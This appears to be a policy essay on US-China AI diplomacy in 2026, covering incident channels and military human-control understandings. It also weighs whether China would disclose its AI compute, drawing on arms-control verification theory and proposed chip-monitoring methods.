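China accepted it within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the statements the White House and China's State Council issued after Xi's state visit to Washington. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the American statement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between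 their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In Geneva, the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls. In September 2026, Beijing accepted a channel for AI talks even though Washington had kept those controls off the agenda. This is the best evidence so far against a simple version of the nuclear analogy. The Fudan researchers' forecast that the dialogue would move towards export controls was wrong, at least for this round.

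But Beijing had other reasons to agree. Xi was about to make a state visit, and both governments wanted something to announce. Chinese scholars had already proposed an incident channel in May. The channel also requires very little of either side. Bessent said each government should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

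Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent estimate that China would declare its chips if Washington offered to do the same. A government willing to declare its chips would almost certainly accept an incident channel, say with 95 percent probability. A government determined to hide them would probably accept one too, say with 85 percent probability, because it could still decide what to report.

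(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.11

The analyst should therefore raise the estimate only from 10 to 11 percent. The inputs are invented, but similar numbers give a similar answer, because nearly any Chinese government would have accepted the channel. The first real alert would be much more informative, particularly if China reported something embarrassing that Washington had not discovered.

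The channel could fail. Kimmel warns that the two countries may mean different things by words such as "secure" and "controllable", with one side thinking of protecting users and the other of protecting its technology from foreigners. They could also disagree about what counts as a serious incident. Open-weight models add to the difficulty. If a criminal in Europe uses a downloaded copy of a Chinese model to attack a hospital, the developer and Beijing may not know about it until the victim does.

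China has also declined to use such arrangements when relations were bad. In 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A year earlier, China had suspended climate talks and several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. Kimmel cites both cases as warnings for AI talks.

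Washington may have wanted more than the channel. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the September talks that American negotiators intended to ask AI laboratories on both sides to share information about threats. The statements after the summit contain no such commitment. China may have refused, or the Americans may have dropped the idea or never raised it. This is the closest thing in the public record to China rejecting a request for AI data, but it is too uncertain to count as a rejection.

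### Shenzhen, November 2026

The two leaders next met on 19 November 2026, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, the same day the American rule on foreign data centres took effect. They still discussed AI, though Beijing could have cancelled that discussion in protest, as it had cancelled earlier talks because of Taiwan.

Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange on testing practices. He had said the week before that it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times.

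In Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) indicates that they had taken similar positions at the White House in September.

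Xi may be no readier than Trump to disclose anything. He can support safety and human control without disclosing any figures, and Trump could reject global rules but still exchange data with Beijing. Their positions do show that American reluctance could block an agreement even if China's attitude changed.

Bessent described the understanding on human involvement in military decisions as the main result. AsiaOne reported that he also said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". That covers far more weapons than the 2024 statement did, but the word "major" gives each army wide discretion over which actions count. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails". Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into how to define it.

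Little has happened in public since. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). It is unclear whether the exchange on testing practices took place, or whether officials held a separate November session of the dialogue. The disputes over chips and export controls remain (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

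### What nobody has asked for

| Meeting | Subject | China's response | Did it involve chip, training or test data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Extreme risks from AI | Took part, but objected to chip controls | No |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Agreed | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new AI dialogue | Agreed and announced it | No |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Alerts about serious incidents | Agreed within a week | No, though an alert could reveal what a model had done |
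| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, and testing practices | Agreed on the first, by Bessent's account; no known result on the second | Methods of testing, but not results |

Governments make requests in private, so the public record may be incomplete. But Washington has been open about wanting China's warhead numbers. If it wanted China's chip numbers as much, American officials would probably have said so by now.

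One likely reason Washington hasn't asked China for a declaration is that Beijing could ask for the same in return. Washington can also restrict chips and test Chinese open-weight models without one.

An American company has already turned down at least one Chinese request for access. According to Semafor, The New York Times reported that Anthropic had refused to let a Chinese think tank use its Mythos model. This was a company's response to a think tank, not an exchange between governments. The refusal was reasonable, since Mythos is very good at finding ways to break into computers. But if a Chinese company had refused an American research institute for the same reason, many people in Washington would have cited it as proof that China was secretive.

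The forecast can't be tested until Washington offers to exchange data on AI compute and capabilities. China has a long record on nuclear disclosure partly because other governments kept asking about its arsenal. Two years of AI talks can't provide a comparable record while the questions put to Beijing remain so easy.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials talk about AI governance mostly in terms of purposes and procedures. China wants the United Nations to play the central role and rules to rest on "broad consensus", according to Geopolitechs. Before the Beijing summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check their brakes before setting off. In September, Xi told Trump that they could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese summary described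 in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

A negotiator cannot tell from this record whether China would let anyone check a declaration about AI. But Beijing's demand for consensus resembles what it has said about nuclear transparency since 1991, and its 2025 white paper covers both subjects. A Chinese official could use the same argument to reject a chip registry.

Scholars have made more detailed proposals. AI Safety in China collected several of them in May 2026 and cautioned that they were not government policy.

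Xiao Qian, the deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, considers a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic". Xiao prefers narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on how to evaluate models, exercises based on imagined accidents, and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. That risk gives China a selfish reason to report its own accidents, much as it has one to announce missile launches.

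Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to build on the 2024 nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and would instead have China and the United States agree on red lines for its use. More detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling risk would follow, and these could eventually require each country to describe how it uses AI in its command system. That would be a far more sensitive step than the 2024 statement.

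Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closest to setting terms for disclosure. Cai favours exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, with reciprocity as the first principle. That principle would also apply to red-teaming (testing that tries to make a model misbehave). Many Chinese nuclear scholars have argued that the stronger country should disclose more, but Cai asks only for a mutual exchange.

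Cai's second principle is that cooperation should stay within a few high-risk areas, and that AI security should not become an excuse for treating civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services as security threats. Cai does not explicitly reject a full chip registry, but one would fit badly with this principle because it would have to cover the data centres that provide cloud services.

None of the proposals in the newsletter's summary includes counting chips, reporting training runs or inspecting data centres. The scholars may have left these out because they think Beijing would reject them, or because Washington has not raised them either. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, is more ambitious in principle, writing that only China and the United States can lead the world towards an effective framework for governing AI. It listed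 loss of control among the dangers, a concern that Chinese officials had dismissed in Geneva two years earlier, according to attendees.

### What analysts expect

Kimmel's poll covered the seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial expert dialogues or AI safety work. Both groups rated each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and on its value in reducing serious risks.

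Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much more pessimistic about whether it would work. Even the two topics they thought likelier than not to succeed only just passed 50 percent. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The topics that did best on both measures combined were:

- the risk that AI models could help someone make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons;
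- controls on models to prevent biological attacks;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

A government could discuss any of these without declaring its compute.

With only seven people in a group, one person changing a score by one point moves the average by 0.14, which could push a borderline topic across the line. The groups also have different experiences. Former officials remember many failed negotiations, while people who spend their time on unofficial dialogues presumably believe talking helps. Neither group has seen Beijing respond to a formal request for AI data.

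Kimmel also suspects that China may see proposals to declare compute as a covert way to contain it. China's conduct since 2024 only partly fits Kimmel's view that it avoids negotiating from "behind". It has done so several times, about an incident channel and human control of weapons. But it has not accepted any limit on its AI development or disclosed anything about its compute in these talks, so Kimmel could still be right about requests for limits and disclosure, which matter most.

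McGuire is more pessimistic. McGuire writes that leading strategists in China's army have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to Washington weakened the Soviet Union. McGuire infers that Beijing would treat any agreement limiting its AI as arms control, and would probably break it. The strategists' writings are good evidence of how part of the army thinks, but weaker evidence about the current dialogue, because trade officials run it and it has not yet involved limits.

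Before the Beijing summit, McGuire called nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", predicting that the two countries would not give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. That prediction had a partial test in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi appear to have extended the principle of human involvement to major military operations in general. McGuire could reply that neither army has given up anything, because a general who approves an AI system's plan with one click is technically involved. That reply is hard to dismiss until the governments explain the understanding.

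McGuire also thinks Chinese leaders lack the caution that Americans and Russians learned from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline nine months after that crisis. Washington and Beijing have agreed on an AI incident channel without a comparable crisis, which is mildly encouraging, although they have yet to show they will use it.

Kimmel and McGuire are both sceptical about Chinese disclosure, but their reasoning leads to opposite predictions. If Kimmel is right that China avoids negotiating from behind, it should become more willing to discuss its compute as it catches up. McGuire thinks China will bargain seriously only if it falls so far behind that it loses hope of catching up and fears American AI. McGuire therefore wants tighter chip controls to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. A wider gap in 2027 would help show who is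 right, provided Washington still wanted an agreement when it was that far ahead.

More hopeful analysts expect progress to come from regular contact. Concordia AI's newsletter said in May that the new dialogue could lead to "more substantive breakthroughs", and cited the 2024 nuclear statement as a precedent. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in September that working-level and military contacts could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy alone. In the United States, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that experts at the Brookings Institution discussed practical approaches to AI dialogue in October.

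Each agreement of the past two years has been a little broader than the one before, which fits the hopeful analysts' view quite well. But every step so far has been a promise or a procedure, and China's nuclear promises and launch notices never led it to publish its warhead total. If the AI dialogue develops differently, the change will most likely start with the exchange on testing practices, because officials who compare methods will eventually want to compare some results.

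## When the weaker side gains from disclosure, and how to limit what it exposes

A weaker country can gain more from disclosure than it loses, although the forecast assumes otherwise. It may badly want to know what the leader is doing, or want limits that slow the leader down, and it may accept some exposure in return. How much it accepts will depend on what each check reveals.

### Enough monitoring, but not too much

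Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both would save money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a country can prove it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect it, but the inspectors would also see more than whether it is cheating.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay. It also can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. An agreement is possible only if some method of monitoring falls between these limits:

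lowest detection rate that deters cheating ≤ detection rate ≤ highest rate that is safe for the monitored state

Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to verify an agreement. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections, because a country could hardly hide a battleship while building it. If outside observation isn't enough, the monitored state has to allow inspections. In the model, it always does so if inspections carry no military risk, however tempting it is to cheat.

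Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to each side. A state that cheats undetected gains another 12, and one that gets caught loses its 4. If inspectors catch 80 percent of violations, the average result of cheating is:

0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.8

Cheating is therefore not worthwhile, and any detection rate above 75 percent would deter it. But the inspected state also has to take into account what inspectors learn about its other secrets.

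| Method | Violations detected | Benefit to the inspected state | Cost of exposure | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad inspection | 80% | 4 | 6 | −2, so it refuses |
| Narrower method | 80% | 4 | 3 | +1, so it accepts |
| Narrower method, extended to satisfy the other side | 95% | 4 | 5 | −1, so it refuses |

In the last row, the monitoring state loses the agreement because it asked for more certainty than it needs to deter cheating.

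A concession could make the broad inspection worthwhile for both sides. The monitoring state also gains 4, so it could offer a concession worth 3 and leave both sides ahead by 1. For China, the obvious concession would be access to chips. But Washington could restore a chip control after a few months, and China could not take back the information it had disclosed. For Coe and Vaynman, the central problem is that the monitoring state can't reliably promise not to exploit what it learns.

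Being the weaker side affects this calculation only if weakness makes exposure more harmful, as it did for Britain between the world wars. The Admiralty opposed inspections partly because Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. China's chip shortage is already well known, and Chinese experts discuss it openly, so a declaration would mostly reveal how China copes with it.

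Closed government can also make disclosure riskier. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a state that keeps many secrets at the same sites, since inspectors may discover all of them. If that is China's main worry, catching up with the United States would not remove it.

A refusal can also mislead the other side. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Saddam feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him, with good reason, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. If China kept inspectors out of a data centre, Washington could not safely conclude that the site housed a forbidden project.

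The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how narrower inspections can succeed. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. The United States later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

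Soviet leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. If China's secrecy is also partly bureaucratic habit, its leaders could overrule the officials who defend it.

### Telling military and civilian uses apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how deeply each technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely integrated. Technologies with both problems fall into a "dead zone", where states have rarely reached agreement. Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons are in this zone, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join them.

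The risk of exposing secrets is a strong argument against limits on military AI, because an inspector might have to read a system's code to find out what it is for, and the same code could be part of other weapons or commercial products. It is a weaker argument against a rule on training runs. If the rule covers every run above a certain size, the monitor doesn't need to know whether the model is for military or commercial use.

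Integration is still a problem, because one cluster may serve a company's customers, its researchers and an intelligence agency. Daley therefore places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to recognise and don't move, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

If monitors can reliably recognise a large training run, compute is like warships and aircraft, which are widely used but easy to identify. States have often managed to limit such weapons. Vaynman and Volpe found eight cases in which agreements relied on intelligence alone, and others in which inspectors could visit only certain ports or zones. Whether monitors can recognise a training run that reliably is still an open technical question.

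For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, although a government can then respond only after the damage is done. The agreements on AI between the United States and China so far fit this advice, since they cover conduct rather than what either country has.

### Better analysis makes better spying

Better AI analysis could detect more violations from less data, but Daley argues that it would also extract more secrets from the same data. A series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of when chips were unavailable could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine either with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and store the data until it had a better model to analyse them.

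In the worked example, better analysis could raise the harm from exposure under the narrower method from 3 to 5, even with no additional inspectors. The inspected state would then try to supply less data. The other side would be less sure of compliance, its politicians would demand more access, and the inspected state would worry more about spying. Daley therefore thinks a technically better monitor can make an agreement harder to reach.

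The level of certainty a treaty requires is also a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that no seismologist had calculated either number. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. Negotiators of an AI agreement would similarly have to decide the smallest undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly they must detect it.

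Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. This would give China more than an inspector's promise to ignore what he sees. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole agreement between rival states. No filter could stop American intelligence agencies from combining the official data with their own.

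### Who wants limits?

Daley thinks the laggard may want advance notice of training runs more than the leader does. If Beijing knew that an unusually large American run was under way, it could strengthen its cyber defences and speed up its own projects before the model was finished. The United States would lose some of the advantage of surprise. It would receive the same notice from China, but news of a run that will probably end up behind the frontier is less valuable.

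China would also give up less than the United States by reporting the size of finished training runs, because its developers already publish more about theirs. The claim that equal disclosure hurts the weaker side more may be backwards for this kind of information.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants limits in order to slow everyone else. They see this as a reason to refuse a treaty, and they expect that American courts would enforce one at home while the Communist Party made sure nobody in China obeyed it. They want Washington to restrict China's access to technology unilaterally instead.

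Their evidence that Beijing wants limits is thin. It consists mainly of China's 2025 action plan for AI governance and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they describe as being about cooperation, sharing technology and governance frameworks. Those aims suggest that China wants access to technology and a say in the rules, but not necessarily a cap on training runs. Vaynman and Volpe have the opposite impression, that China is unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up.

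The two views are compatible if Beijing wants limits on the United States but not on itself. An agreement would have to bind both countries, so an offer of equal limits with inspections would reveal more about Beijing's intentions than another speech about cooperation. If China asked for the limits but rejected every workable check, Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion would seem much more justified.

The risk of cheating is a reason to insist on verification. Dodge and Hochberg reply that verification is almost impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. The argument is right about how people use models, but it applies less to a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months. They also cite Soviet treaty violations, which are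 a fair warning against relying on signed promises alone.

Their preferred policy would also give China more reason to withhold its chip data. A refusal would then be partly a response to American policy, so it would be poor evidence that Beijing rejects disclosure in principle.

Domestic politics in either country could also change the prospects for disclosure. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as after a change of leader, can open the way to arms control. States that previously relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, whereas states that expect deception enter agreements only with intensive verification. Many people in Washington expect deception from Beijing, so they might respond to a sudden opening by asking for the kind of inspections that China finds most threatening.

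### Would Washington open its own laboratories?

American governments have worried for a century that inspections would expose their own secrets. Between the world wars, officials feared that inspections would show Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines. In a 1951 report on disarmament, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. The Senate later added limits on chemical weapons inspections.

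In AI, the leader has more secrets worth copying. China risks most by revealing its chips, while the United States risks most by revealing its methods. If the narrower method in the table harmed China by 3 but the United States by 5, the United States would be the one to refuse.

Recent American policy supports this. In a June 2026 letter, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release, according to the journal version of Dodge and Hochberg's article. They call the letter very vague, and it was unclear whether it restricted the models, their use or both. Even so, a government with these worries would probably not let Chinese officials examine how a company trained such models.

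In its statements from the 2026 talks, the United States never offered to admit Chinese inspectors, so we don't know how it would respond to a specific proposal. It did accept inspections in 1987, after it found a version that protected its secrets.

### What each method would reveal

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The most popular methods are among those that reveal the most. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only four include cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

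The readiness ratings in this table mostly follow Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assesses 20 mechanisms.

| Method | What the other government would learn | Readiness | Would it answer a Chinese fear of exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips there are, who owns them and where they are | Needs engineering, but no new science | No, because the registry itself is the exposure |
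| Power and site monitoring | A site's size and when it is busy | Ready for rough estimates | Partly |
| Tamper-evident logs from the chips | When the chips worked and how much computing they did | Needs research | Partly, if someone both sides trust holds the logs |
| Cryptographic proof about a workload | Ideally, only whether a declared run obeyed the rule | Needs research | Yes, if it works |
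| Inspectors | Whatever they can see, and whatever staff tell them | Ready | No, unless strict rules limit what they see |

"Ready" means that the method exists and works elsewhere. No government has used any of these methods to verify an AI agreement with a rival.

A developer can combine logs with cryptographic proofs. During training, software on the chips periodically saves a copy of the model and calculates its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. The developer gives the monitor only the hashes. Later the monitor picks a few segments of the run at random, and the developer supplies the saved copies and training data for those segments. A computer that both sides trust then repeats the calculations and checks whether the results match.

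With this method, a monitor can become much more certain while seeing only slightly more of the run. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has misreported a tenth of them. A monitor that checks 16 at random has about an 81 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. Checking 29 raises the chance to 95 percent, and the monitor still sees less than 3 percent of the run. The demand for 95 percent detection that ruined the agreement in the earlier example might therefore be harmless here.

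But researchers have yet to develop a version that is both secure and efficient. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else, currently take too much computing to cover a whole training run. Some Nvidia chips can sign a statement about the work they have done, but Ansari reports that this did not yet work for jobs spread across many chips, which includes every large training run.

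Tests of outside sensors are also at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a sensor to check the declared work of a single chip rather than a data centre, and did not test the sensor against an operator who adapts to it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that an agreement wouldn't depend on one method. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes are closest to ready because they need no new technology. But they would encourage Chinese engineers to report to foreigners, which Beijing would probably see as espionage even if the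 reports were confidential and narrow.

The technical layers may take too long to help with an early agreement. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based controls need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be widespread enough in mid-2032 at the earliest.

Even a perfect cryptographic proof would cover only the chips China had declared. To be confident that no large run was happening elsewhere, Washington would also need to know roughly how many other chips China had and how it was using them. The least revealing method therefore depends on a chip count, which is the disclosure China has most reason to resist. Outside estimates can't fully replace that count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies, but could attribute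 another 1.12 million only to China as a whole.

China could perhaps submit its inventory in sealed form, giving the monitor a hash of each site's record and opening only the records the monitor picked to check. Washington would learn about a few sites at a time and could still detect later changes to the list. It would have to accept not seeing the other records, and its critics would object.

An international body could hold the records instead, which would suit China's preference for multilateral arrangements. Coe and Vaynman think a neutral monitor could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security if it reported only whether a country was complying. But Chinese officials could cite the CIA's penetration of the Iraq inspections as a reason not to trust such a monitor.

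### Whose hardware would do the checking?

Methods that rely on a chip's own security features also require trust in the chip's maker. Nvidia builds secret keys into its H100s at the factory, and the chips use them to prove that they are genuine and running approved software. China would have to trust that neither Nvidia nor the US government had kept a hidden way in. Beijing's public accusations over the H20 make that trust seem unlikely. Washington would have the same doubts about a report from a Huawei chip.

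Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. They suggest open designs that anyone can examine and scans to check that finished chips match them. For monitoring from outside the chip, they propose devices that both governments have vetted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a whole cluster, as evidence of what the cluster did, without needing a processor that both sides trust. China could probably accept equipment of this kind more easily than a security feature that only Nvidia fully understands.

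A disclosure agreement would be harder to accept if it included remote shutdown. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. Ansari expects many countries to object to remote shutdown because it would give chip-making states, currently mainly the United States, power over everyone else's computing. Some researchers would require several governments to approve each shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details. A negotiator who mainly wants information from China would do better to leave kill switches out.

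The two countries could start testing equipment before they agree on any limits. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley wants a faster version for AI, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Engineers could use a small cluster and a non-sensitive model to measure what each device detects and what confidential information it exposes. China could take part without disclosing any of its actual chip holdings.
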